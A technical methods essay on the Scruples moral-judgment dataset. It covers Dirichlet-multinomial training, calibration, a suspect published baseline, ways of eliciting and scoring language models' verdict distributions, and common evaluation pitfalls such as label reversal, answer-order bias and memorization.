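The Allen Institute for AI explains in its online demonstration that a larger sum of alphas means a more certain prediction. For volunteering at a school and fighting with a sibling, the model outputs alphas of 0.58 and 12.40, which sum to a concentration of 13.0. The predicted share of workers who would call fighting the less ethical action has a mean of 0.955 and a standard deviation of about 0.055, so the model predicts with fair confidence that nearly all of them would.

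The other example is a two-sentence Anecdote titled "Never texting back", whose author always forgets to answer friends' messages. Its alphas add up to only 2.9:

| Verdict | Alpha | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| AUTHOR | 1.154 | 39.7% |
| OTHER | 0.915 | 31.5% |
| NOBODY | 0.540 | 18.6% |
| INFO | 0.231 | 7.9% |
| EVERYBODY | 0.069 | 2.4% |

The standard deviation of the AUTHOR share is about 25 percentage points, so the forecast is very uncertain. A higher concentration also means that one more vote would move the forecast less. A vote for AUTHOR would raise that share from 40% to $(1.154 + 1)/(2.908 + 1)$, or 55%, while a vote for fighting would raise its share only from 95.5% to 95.8%.

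A standard formula divides the total uncertainty of such a forecast in two. The total is the entropy of the mean shares. The intrinsic part is the average entropy of the distributions that the model considers possible, which for a Dirichlet with concentration $A$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)] = \psi(A + 1) - \sum_j \frac{\alpha_j}{A}\,\psi(\alpha_j + 1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function. Whatever remains is model uncertainty. For the volunteering pair the total is 0.18 nats, of which 16% is model uncertainty. For the texting Anecdote it is 1.33 nats, of which 30% is. By this measure, the model attributes most of its doubt in both cases to disagreement among voters.

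### Temperature scaling and the 2020 scores

Neural networks often give probabilities that are too extreme. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every raw score by one number, $T$, before the softmax. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities and a value below 1 sharpens them, but the favored verdict stays the same. On the tipping Anecdote, where two of five voters blamed the author, a forecast of 1% AUTHOR and 99% OTHER has a cross-entropy of 1.848. Setting $T = 2$ changes the forecast to 9% and 91% and lowers the cross-entropy to 1.01, while $T = 5$ changes it to 29% and 71% and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.70.

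Lourie and colleagues fitted $T$ on the development set for each model and reported all cross-entropies for scaled predictions. This makes the comparison fairer, since a model's score doesn't suffer merely because its predictions are uniformly overconfident. They trained the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa once on majority labels and once with the new layer. The table gives the test scores.

| Model | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Anecdotes, macro F1 | Dilemmas, cross-entropy | Dilemmas, macro F1 |
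|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior (ignores the text) | 1.609 | 0.161 | 0.693 | 0.342 |
| Logistic regression on words or characters | 1.609 | 0.192 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| BERT, majority labels | 1.086 | 0.216 | 0.606 | 0.720 |
| BERT, Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.063 | 0.259 | 0.593 | 0.737 |
| RoBERTa, majority labels | 1.046 | 0.305 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| RoBERTa, Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.030 | 0.302 | 0.566 | 0.783 |

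Both models are far weaker than current ones, but their scores remain the reference point for later work on the corpus, partly because almost nobody has publicly added to them. The official leaderboard has two entries, both from Lourie and colleagues and dated August 2022. It lists BERT with the new layer first at "106%" and RoBERTa second at "103%". These are cross-entropies of 1.06 and 1.03, which the site displays as percentages. Lower is better, but the site ranks them from high to low, so the worse model is in first place. The Allen Institute for AI announced on its *Leaderboards* site that the site would stop accepting submissions in mid-May 2025, so the ranking cannot be used to identify the best current result.

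### A baseline that is too weak

On the Anecdotes, the class prior has a score of 1.609, which is exactly the score of an even spread over five verdicts. That can't be right for a sensible constant prediction. Always predicting the development set's overall vote percentages gives a cross-entropy per vote of

$$-(0.298 \ln 0.298 + 0.544 \ln 0.544 + 0.048 \ln 0.048 + 0.089 \ln 0.089 + 0.021 \ln 0.021) = 1.134$$

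Lourie and colleagues explain that calibration smooths any model worse than the uniform distribution until it matches that distribution. That doesn't account for the prior's score of 1.609, because a prior based on the actual frequencies should be much better than uniform to begin with. Six other simple models also score exactly 1.609, including logistic regression, which could have learned the overall frequencies without using the text. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the simple models' probabilities were produced or scaled for this part of the corpus. The printed 0.693 for the Dilemmas is correct, because the prior there is 50/50.

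The 1.134 is an average over votes, while the published scores average over Anecdotes, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The class prior's F1 gives some idea of the difference. The prior always answers OTHER, so its F1 is zero on the other four classes, and its development macro F1 of 0.164 means an F1 of 0.82 on OTHER. Its recall on OTHER is 1, so its precision must be about 0.69. This means OTHER is the majority label on roughly 69% of the development Anecdotes, although it receives only 54.4% of the individual votes.

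The average vote share of OTHER per Anecdote is therefore probably above 54.4%, which would make the verdicts easier to predict without reading the Anecdotes. If the average shares were 60% OTHER, 25% AUTHOR and 15% for the rest, a constant prediction would score about 1.08, about the same as BERT trained on majority labels.

A user can settle the matter with a few lines of code by averaging the released vote shares over the training Anecdotes, counting each Anecdote once, and using the result as the prediction for every test Anecdote. Any study that reports a cross-entropy on the Anecdotes should include this baseline's score, because the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. The next table gives the best 2020 model's improvement over each baseline as a share of the distance from that baseline to BEST.

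| Baseline | Baseline score | Best model | BEST | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes, as printed | 1.609 | 1.030 | 0.742 | 67% |
| Anecdotes, overall vote percentages | 1.134 | 1.030 | 0.742 | 27% |
| Anecdotes, if the constant scores 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.030 | 0.742 | 15% |
| Dilemmas | 0.693 | 0.566 | 0.498 | 65% |

Comparison with a proper baseline shows that the model learned a good deal about the Dilemmas and rather little about the Anecdotes. The model seems to have done equally well on both parts of the corpus only when it is compared with the printed baseline.

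### Whether long stories are the difficulty

Lourie and colleagues suggest that models struggle with the Anecdotes more because the narratives are complex than because the models lack basic ethical judgments. The corrected baseline fits this suggestion better than the printed one, since it widens the gap between the Anecdotes and the Dilemmas. The results of simple models also fit it. Logistic regression on words or characters reached an F1 of 0.643 on the Dilemmas, so vocabulary alone carries some information there. In an Anecdote, several people do several things, and much depends on who did what first.

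The comparison still can't isolate the effect of the narrative, because the Anecdotes also have five classes instead of two, different voters, uneven numbers of votes, and verdicts from readers who could see one another's comments. A model could interpret a story correctly and still fail to predict when this forum's voters choose OTHER rather than NOBODY.

Some of the difficulty may also have come from missing text rather than poor understanding. An Anecdote averages 411 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and BERT and RoBERTa can process at most 512 word pieces at a time, so many of the longer posts probably lost part of their text.

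A cleaner test would hold the voters fixed and vary the text. One could train the same model to predict the forum's votes from the Anecdotes' titles alone, from short summaries and from the full posts. If the full posts gave no better predictions than the titles, the model would not be using the story. If summaries gave better predictions than full posts, length or complexity would be the obstacle. Having crowd workers judge the full stories would isolate the effect of the other factor, the difference between the two groups of voters.

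### Majority labels, vote shares or counts

RoBERTa with the new layer had the best cross-entropy on both parts, but the layer both lets the model express a concentration and trains it on all the votes. To find out which change matters, Lourie and colleagues trained the same models in four ways. "Soft" training uses cross-entropy against the vote shares, and "counts" treats every vote as a separate training example. The table gives cross-entropies on the development set.

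| Training method | BERT, Anecdotes | RoBERTa, Anecdotes | BERT, Dilemmas | RoBERTa, Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.081 | 1.043 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
| Soft | 1.053 | 1.027 | 0.594 | 0.570 |
| Counts | 1.074 | 1.045 | 0.598 | 0.570 |
| Dirichlet-multinomial | 1.059 | 1.027 | 0.595 | 0.570 |

Soft training matched or slightly beat the Dirichlet-multinomial layer in every column. On the Anecdotes it also gave RoBERTa a higher F1, 0.346 compared with 0.296. The improvement over majority labels therefore seems to come almost entirely from using all the votes, which a model with an ordinary softmax can also do.

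The Dilemmas results give a rough measure of the noise in the table. Every Dilemma has five votes, so soft and counts training differ there only by a constant factor in the loss, yet BERT gets 0.594 with one and 0.598 with the other. Differences of 0.004 may therefore be noise, and most of the differences between soft and Dirichlet-multinomial training are smaller than that.

Counts training did badly on the Anecdotes because a post with a thousand votes has a thousand times the weight of a post with one. Soft training gives both the same weight. Lourie and colleagues say that the Dirichlet-multinomial loss also favors posts with many votes, and suggest reweighting it. This is true, but the effect levels off. Under that model, $N$ votes on one item are worth about

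$$\frac{N(1 + A)}{N + A}$$

independent votes as evidence about the mean. With a concentration of 2.9, one vote is worth 1, eight votes are worth 2.9, and a thousand are worth 3.9. That may be why the loss avoids most of the harm that counts training does.

Training on the spread of votes also helped in later experiments on other data. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on top of fixed text or image representations, with either majority labels or vote shares. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the cross-entropy above the entropy floor. Vote shares reduced it from 0.367 to 0.319 (13%) on natural language inference, from 0.430 to 0.361 (16%) on politeness ratings and from 0.596 to 0.406 (32%) on ambiguous images, without lowering accuracy. The average reduction is about 20%, although the paper's abstract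 gives it as 32%. The politeness data are the closest to Scruples, with 6.7 annotators per item.

The gains in Scruples look small beside these, at 1% to 3% of the cross-entropy. One reason is that cross-entropy includes the entropy floor, which no training can remove. Temperature scaling is probably another reason. A model trained on majority labels tends to be overconfident about divided items, and scaling corrects the average overconfidence before the scores are compared, so the remaining gain comes from predicting which items divide people.

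Results on moral content are more mixed. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, trained RoBERTa to predict which moral foundations or values annotators saw in tweets, Reddit posts and arguments. Compared with averaging five models trained on majority labels, training one model on the spread of annotations lowered the total variation distance from 0.134 to 0.122 on the arguments and from 0.113 to 0.103 on the Reddit posts. On the tweets, the distance fell only from 0.119 to 0.117, and a different distance measure favored the majority-label models. On the Reddit posts, the model trained on the spread was too uncertain when annotators agreed. A user of Scruples should check for the same fault, for example by scoring the model on near-unanimous Anecdotes with many votes.

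Vote shares based on five people are noisy, and a model can overfit to them. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tried showing the model one vote per item at a time. In their multipass version, each pass through the data uses the next vote on every item. Over five passes, a pair with a four-to-one vote appears four times with one label and once with the other. The average loss is the same as with vote shares, and only the order of presentation differs.

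The test used images of ten kinds of objects. With five votes per image, the one-vote-at-a-time methods scored between 0.556 and 0.565 in cross-entropy, against 0.586 for vote shares. With the full set of roughly fifty votes, there was no clear difference between the two approaches, and both were far better than majority labels, at about 0.51 against 0.73. These results come from a small image network trained from scratch, so they may not carry over to a pretrained language model. But multipass is worth trying before anything more elaborate, because it requires nothing extra and suits the Anecdotes, where it gives every post the same weight however many votes it has. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an extensive 2025 study in which vote shares and separate votes both beat more complex methods.

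### What the concentration measures

The Dirichlet-multinomial layer is therefore justified only if its concentration is meaningful. Cross-entropy can't test this because it depends only on the mean, so a model could have an excellent cross-entropy even if its concentration were meaningless.

With one vote per item, the concentration would be meaningless. The probability of a single vote for verdict $j$ is $\alpha_j / A$, which is the softmax probability. Multiplying all the alphas by ten leaves this probability unchanged, so every concentration would fit the data equally well. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proved this for losses of the same form with one label per item in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a distribution over probabilities directly. When they trained 40 networks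 on the same 1,000 examples from different random starting points, the estimated parameters varied widely. Adding a penalty for overconfidence stabilized the parameters, but the strength of the penalty then determined how uncertain the model appeared.

A related family of methods, which draws possible distributions from the model's prediction and averages their losses, has the opposite problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that a model trained this way minimises its loss by putting all its belief on a single distribution. Even after two or three coin tosses, it would give a single value for the coin's bias with complete certainty. They argue that the problem is fundamental, because model uncertainty is a state of the learner and the data contain no true value to compare it with. *On Second-Order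 Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the argument and concludes that no loss seems to reward honest reports of model uncertainty the way cross-entropy rewards honest probabilities.

Scruples escapes the simplest version of this criticism because most of its items have several votes. The chance that two voters both choose verdict $j$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{A} \cdot \frac{\alpha_j + 1}{A + 1}$$

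and this does depend on the concentration. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the point with X-rays. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast for a whole group of scans. Every scan might be ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not. One doctor's opinion per scan gives an even mix of answers in both cases. With two opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half the scans in the ambiguous group and never in the other. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses the same idea to train models on pairs of answers, so that the effect of seeing one answer on the prediction of the next reveals what the model didn't know.

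Ahdritz and colleagues also proved that if a model trained on such data is well calibrated in this stronger sense, its intrinsic uncertainty equals the true disagreement, averaged over all items that receive the same prediction. Its model uncertainty equals the variation in the underlying distributions among those items. So the concentration describes how much the underlying distributions vary among items the model can't tell apart. This is useful, but narrower than "how sure the model is".

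The distinction hardly matters for the Dilemmas. The workers saw only the two phrases, so a model that had fully learned how they read them could in principle predict each split exactly. Any remaining variation is something the model has failed to learn. For the Anecdotes, some of the variation may come from edits, replies and other comments that are not in the model's input. The layer would count that variation as model uncertainty, even though no amount of training could remove it.

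The concentration is also unreliable where the model has little relevant training data. The texting Anecdote has twelve words including its title, while the corpus average is 411 tokens. The model's low concentration for it looks appropriate, but the training doesn't guarantee a low concentration for unfamiliar texts.

Overfitting is another danger. The Dirichlet-multinomial probability of a set of vote counts is an average of multinomial probabilities, so it cannot exceed the multinomial probability at the observed vote shares. A network that memorizes the training items can therefore lower its loss by matching each item's shares and increasing the concentration without limit, which again produces the false certainty that Bengs and colleagues described. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of how people click on search results, accepts the criticism of evidential methods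 and treats them as a heuristic. It uses early stopping and a penalty on narrow distributions to keep the concentration from growing this way.

Held-out votes provide a direct check on the predicted concentrations. Among the development Dilemmas for which a model predicts an even split with a concentration of 2, about a third should have unanimous votes. If only 13% do, the model should have predicted a concentration nearer 10. Lourie and colleagues illustrate the separation with plots of individual predictions. The plots show that the layer can express different degrees of doubt, but not that those degrees are right. A further test would compare the model's Dirichlet-multinomial loss on held-out counts with the loss from one fixed concentration for all items, to see whether predicting a separate concentration for each item improves the fit.

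Temperature scaling complicates this check, because dividing the raw scores by $T$ raises every alpha to the power $1/T$. With $T = 2$, the alphas for the volunteering pair would change from 0.58 and 12.40 to 0.76 and 3.52. The mean would fall from 0.96 to 0.82 and the concentration from 13.0 to 4.3. Choosing a temperature to improve cross-entropy ignores the change in concentration. Anyone who wants to use the concentration should fit both a temperature and a constant added to all the scores, using the Dirichlet-multinomial loss on the development counts. The constant can then correct the concentration without changing the mean.

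## Eliciting and scoring a language model's verdict distribution

A model trained on the vote counts outputs a distribution for every item, but a general-purpose language model outputs text, so a researcher has to choose how to get a distribution from it. This choice can matter more than the choice of model. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared predicted answers to opinion questions with people's real answers. GPT-4's average total variation distance ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 depending on the method. With the best method, all five models tested scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

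The work has six steps:

1. Choose the Anecdotes or the Dilemmas, tune the prompt on the development set, and score the final version once on the test set.
2. Fix the label set and apply it to the votes and the predictions alike.
3. Write the prompt, with a definition of every label.
4. Obtain a distribution for each item.
5. Score it against the raw vote shares with cross-entropy and total variation distance.
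6. Compute the reference points on the same items: an even spread, a constant prediction and BEST.

On the test Dilemmas, predicting an even split gives a cross-entropy of 0.693, and BEST is 0.498. If unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two votes are equally common, the corresponding total variation distances are about 0.30 and 0.14.

### Whose verdict the prompt asks for

Researchers can ask a model for its own verdict on who is in the wrong, or for its forecast of the share of the forum's readers who would blame the author. The two answers can differ widely. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Every model nearly always answered that it is right to report the crime. The models answered much less often that people do report it, especially when the culprit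 was close to the witness. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their view of what is right. The forecasts concerned behavior rather than blame, so the gap on Scruples may be smaller, but researchers should still report which question they asked.

A suitable forecasting prompt for a Dilemma is "One hundred Mechanical Turk workers each chose the less ethical of these two actions. How many chose each?" The prompt for an Anecdote should name the forum and the period, and explain what OTHER means.

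The prompt's format also affects the verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models for verdicts on posts from the same forum. Structured prompts that differed only in the placement of the instructions or the order of verdict and explanation produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. The sample had equal numbers of four verdicts, so it probably had a higher share of difficult posts than the forum does. Still, a result from one prompt could depend partly on its format. *ProMoral-Bench* also found that Llama 3.3 did notably badly on Scruples without worked examples, and gained most from examples with brief reasoning. Trying three or four formats on the development set and reporting the range of scores would show how much the score depends on the prompt.

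### Three ways to obtain the distribution

The first method is to read the answer-token probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researcher takes the probabilities of the permitted answers and divides each by their sum. This method needs only one call to the model and has no sampling noise, but not every provider reveals the probabilities. Each answer also has to be a single token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that next-token probabilities don't cover longer answers, such as three-letter airport codes. Labeling the verdicts A to E makes each answer a single token.

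These probabilities measure how likely the model is to give each answer, not the share of people it expects to give that answer. Meister and colleagues showed the difference by telling models a biased coin's chance of heads and asking them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were far from the stated chance, although the models could write out the right percentage or a fairly realistic series of 30 flips. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) points out that token probabilities are also usually much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is.

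The second method, repeated sampling, is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. It works with any model, and it captures variation in the reasoning a model writes before answering. If the model answers immediately at a temperature setting of 1, sampling only gives a noisy estimate of the token probabilities. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. Sampling can also miss rare verdicts. If a model has a 2% chance of answering INFO, 30 samples will contain no INFO answers 55% of the time, and a single human vote for INFO then makes the cross-entropy infinite. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every count, using the same constant for all models.

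Repeated answers also tend to be too uniform. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 verdicts on each of 200 posts and measured their entropy on a scale from 0, for identical answers, to 1, for an even spread over the five classes. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. The two-to-three vote on the tipping Anecdote has an entropy of 0.42 on this scale. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a temperature of 0.4, which made the answers more uniform than a temperature of 1 would have. But *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 1 on posts from the forum and still found that models often gave a single verdict where people were divided. For GPT models, the share of answers that called the conduct acceptable differed from the human share by 0.25 on average, and by 0.34 on the most divided posts.

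The third method is to ask the model to state the shares. It takes one call, works with closed models and asks directly for a forecast. Its weaknesses are formatting errors and round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that models mostly state their confidence in multiples of five. Rounding 2% up to 5% adds only about 0.01 to the cross-entropy, but rounding it down to zero can make the penalty infinite. Researchers should therefore set a minimum share, such as 0.5%, and rescale the others to fit.

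### What the comparisons found

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) provides the most relevant comparison. It collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 Americans on a nine-point scale. Each model was asked for its own rating 500 times per scenario, and separately for the proportion of people who would choose each point. GPT-5's total variation distance from the human ratings was 0.54 with repeated sampling and 0.27 with stated proportions.

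That comparison changes both the elicitation method and whose opinion is requested, because the sampling prompt asked for the model's own opinion and the other prompt asked about people. A second experiment by Dillion and colleagues mostly removes this problem. It used 36 questions about family values from an international survey, and the sampling prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. Stated proportions had an even larger advantage there, so asking about people can't fully explain it.

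The table gives total variation distances, where lower is better.

| Study and model | Questions | Token probabilities | Repeated sampling | Stated shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meister and colleagues, GPT-4 | opinions and book preferences | 0.55 | not tested | 0.23 |
| Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5 | moral scenarios | not tested | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Dillion and colleagues, Qwen-3-32B | moral scenarios | not tested | 0.63 | 0.55 |
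| Dillion and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | family values, all countries | not tested | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Dillion and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | family values, all countries | not tested | 0.55 | 0.24 |

In Meister and colleagues' study, an even spread over the answers had a distance of 0.36, which was better than GPT-4's raw token probabilities. Temperature scaling reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.27, close to that of stated shares, but reduced Llama 3's only from 0.50 to 0.47.

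Stated shares need checking before use, because Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, even with a second attempt after each failure. Dillion and colleagues got better results from Qwen by asking for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, but that method doesn't transfer to Scruples, whose verdicts have no numerical order.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared sampling with stated shares in 120 settings covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. Stated shares were closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of settings on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on the items that divided people most. Sampling usually predicted the majority label better. But the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, so a model that follows it perfectly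 should give the same answer every time. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to sampling as a way of measuring disagreement.

Ni and colleagues also found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did better on the most divided items than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of settings. Prompting the ordinary models to reason step by step usually helped. These models are now old, but a user of Scruples should still compare scores with reasoning on and off where a model allows both.

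The ranking of elicitation methods can reverse for specialized models. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models matched human responses more closely when they stated the distribution, while models built to simulate human behavior did better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled distributions and last on stated ones. A language model fine-tuned on individual Scruples votes would probably behave similarly, because its training makes its answer probabilities match the votes. It is therefore natural to use token probabilities for such a model and stated shares for a general-purpose one.

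### The piano-forum dilemma

One Dilemma shows how much the choice of score matters. The first action is posting amateur work on a piano forum, and the second is being mad at a boyfriend who doesn't trust the writer about where they are. Of the human votes for the less ethical action, 20% went to the first and 80% to the second. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) gives four models' token probabilities for this pair. The scores below are calculated from those figures, with two simple forecasts added.

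| Forecast | Piano post | Boyfriend | Cross-entropy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 20% | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4% | 24.6% | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 99.8% | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.8% | 5.2% | 2.37 | 0.75 |
| Zephyr-7B | 98.2% | 1.8% | 3.20 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o is the only model whose top choice matches the majority's, yet its cross-entropy is worse than Llama's. It gave the piano post a probability of 0.19% before rounding, so each vote against that action carries a penalty of 6.27. One vote in five was against it, which adds 1.25 to GPT-4o's cross-entropy. Llama gave the boyfriend action 24.6%, so its penalty on each of the other four votes is only 1.40.

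Total variation distance has no such steep penalty. GPT-4o misplaced 20 percentage points of probability and Llama misplaced 55, so GPT-4o scores clearly better. The even split scores better than all four models on cross-entropy but worse than GPT-4o on total variation distance.

The order of the two models on cross-entropy also depends on one vote. The models would tie if 19% of workers objected more to the piano post, and the recorded share is 20%, or one worker in five. If that worker had voted with the other four, GPT-4o would have scored 0.002 and Llama 1.40. A single pair can illustrate how the scores work, but ranking the models requires an average over many pairs.

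A study should report both averages, the share of items on which the forecast favors the majority label, and the cross-entropy before and after temperature scaling. A temperature of 4.5 would turn GPT-4o's forecast for this pair into exactly 20/80, but no temperature could bring Llama's cross-entropy below 0.693, because its forecast would still favor the minority label. A large improvement from scaling means that a model mostly favored the majority label but was too confident. Cross-entropy should remain the main score, because total variation distance can give exaggerated forecasts better scores when there are few votes.

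### Why Dirichlet losses are not comparable across datasets

Some studies also report the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, which grows with the number of votes even when the forecast stays the same. With alpha = (1, 1), all $N + 1$ possible splits of $N$ votes are equally likely, so the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{1}{N+1} = \ln(N+1)$$

This is 1.79 for five votes and 3.04 for twenty. Even if a model correctly treated every pair as evenly divided, its average loss would still rise with the number of votes, from 1.52 with five to 2.22 with twenty.

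The number of classes also affects the loss. Eight votes can fall into five classes in 495 ways, so a uniform Dirichlet has a loss of 6.20 on a median Anecdote, over three times its loss on a Dilemma. Senthilkumar and colleagues attribute their higher losses on the Anecdotes to the complexity of the stories, but the larger number of votes alone could produce such a difference.

Dividing by the number of votes doesn't help, because it turns losses of 1.79 and 3.04 into 0.36 and 0.15, which favors items with many votes. It's better to take the model's loss and subtract the loss of one fixed Dirichlet, fitted to the training counts, on the same items. A negative difference means the model's forecasts are better than the Dirichlet's, which ignore the text. The size of the difference still depends on the number of votes per item, so it's useful for ranking models on one dataset but not for judging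 which dataset is harder.

Token probabilities give only the mean of a Dirichlet. To get the alphas, someone has to choose a concentration $A$ and set $\alpha_j = A\hat p_j$. The raw scores behind the probabilities don't determine $A$, because ordinary training gives their overall level no meaning. Senthilkumar and colleagues don't say how they obtained a concentration. The table shows how the losses on the piano pair, with one vote against four, would change under different assumptions.

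| Assumed concentration | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.27 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 3.43 |
| Unlimited | 4.66 | 4.28 |

Raising the concentration improves GPT-4o's loss and worsens Llama's, although neither model's forecast has changed. The simplest defensible assumption is that one concentration applies to all of a model's forecasts. A researcher can fit it on the development counts and report it with the loss. The fitted concentration measures how far the forecasts typically miss, but not how uncertain the model is about a particular item.

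### Five faults and how to test for them

Reversing the labels is the easiest mistake to make with the Dilemmas. Senthilkumar and colleagues print the human shares for the piano pair as "Right" 20% and "Wrong" 80% without naming the actions, but their discussion makes clear that the 80% belongs to the boyfriend action. If it belonged to the piano post, Llama would score an almost perfect 0.51 and GPT-4o would score 5.01. A good test is to run about twenty unanimous pairs with obvious answers and compare the predictions with the original files. Reversing all the labels should make the scores much worse. If the scores improve, the labels were probably already reversed.

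Answer-order effects can look like moral judgments. In the piano prompt, "Yes" stood for the first action and "No" for the second. The three smaller models all favored "Yes", which may reflect a preference for that word or for the first option rather than any view about piano forums. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats stance, position, word and verdict as separate parts of this kind of bias. Researchers can test for order effects by running every pair in both orders, with neutral labels such as A and B. If a model puts 75% on whichever action comes first, the two runs average to 50/50, which shows that the apparent preference came entirely from the order. For the Anecdotes, researchers can rotate the five labels. They should score the averaged forecast and report the average difference between orders.

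Refusals are harder to see with token probabilities, because rescaling the permitted answers' probabilities to sum to 100% hides them. If a model gives 3% to A, 1% to B and 96% to words that begin a refusal, the rescaled forecast looks like a fairly confident 75/25. Researchers should record the total probability on the permitted answers before rescaling, and count unusable replies when sampling or asking the model for shares.

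Leaving out the failures can make a model's score look too good if it fails mostly on divisive items. One way to check is to score the failures as even splits. A model with a cross-entropy of 0.55 on 90% of the Dilemmas and no answer on the rest would then score 0.564. Another is to compare models only on the items they all answered. Dillion and colleagues similarly compared methods for Qwen on the 73 scenarios where all of them had worked.

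Rescaling the probabilities of only some models makes a comparison unfair. Lourie and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every model, so comparing a new model's raw score with their published figures puts the new model at a disadvantage. Senthilkumar and colleagues make this comparison and report no scaling of their own models. A cross-entropy well above 0.693 on the Dilemmas is a clear sign that a model's probabilities were not scaled, because a high enough temperature turns any forecast into an even split, which scores 0.693. Fitting a temperature for every model on the same development items shows whether scaling changes the ranking. For stated shares, this means setting a minimum share, raising each share to the power $1/T$, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

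The last fault is memorization, which is possible because the posts, comments and test counts are public. A direct test is to give a model the first half of a post and check whether it continues the post word for word. A model that does so has memorized the text, but one that doesn't may still have seen the votes.

A second test uses posts written after the model's training data ends. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected posts from January to March 2025 for this reason, and Russo and colleagues used posts from July to December 2024. Newer models may well have been trained on both sets, so a test now needs later posts. A model's lead over a constant prediction should be about as large on the new posts as on the old ones. A much smaller lead could be due to memorization or to changes in the forum.

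Rewriting the posts can make them harder to recognize. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's typical language, then asked it three times whether the story seemed to come from the forum. Only 7.2% of the posts went unrecognized all three times, so those posts may be unusual. Rewriting can also change a model's verdict for reasons unrelated to recognition. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, small surface edits to a story changed 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling it from a different point of view changed 24.3%, even though the conflict was the same. A drop in performance after a rewrite is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless people's verdicts on the rewritten stories stay the same.

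For the Dilemmas, a researcher could run a cleaner test by asking five new workers to judge a few hundred test pairs and scoring the model against both the old and new votes. A model that has learned only how people tend to judge should do about equally well on both sets, while one that has memorized the recorded votes should do better on the old set. Workers' opinions may have changed since 2020, so the researcher should also score RoBERTa, trained only on the training pairs, in the same way. RoBERTa predates the release of the test votes, so if it scores lower on the new votes, the decline must come from changes in the workers or from chance. A clearly larger decline in the newer model's score would point to memorization.

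## What studies using Scruples have found about language models

RoBERTa, which Lourie and colleagues trained on the corpus in 2020, still has the best published cross-entropies on Scruples. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored a current leading language model against the full vote counts of either the Anecdotes or the Dilemmas. The closest attempt, from 2024, covered GPT-4o and three small open models. Later studies have scored models against majority labels, counted how often models decline to take a side, or used newer posts from the same forum.

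### Yes/no probabilities from four models

Senthilkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their prompts contained a few worked examples and asked for "yes" or "no". For a Dilemma, "yes" meant that the first action was less ethical. For an Anecdote, the model read the title, text and action and judged the author's conduct. The researchers used the model's probabilities for the two words as its forecast.

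They then fine-tuned the three open models on the training sets with QLoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The next table combines their results for both parts of the corpus.

| Part | Model | Cross-entropy, original | Cross-entropy, tuned | Dirichlet loss, original | Dirichlet loss, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Zephyr-7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 4.70 | 3.33 |
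| Dilemmas | Mistral-7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 4.51 | 3.21 |
| Dilemmas | Llama, 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 3.45 | 3.29 |
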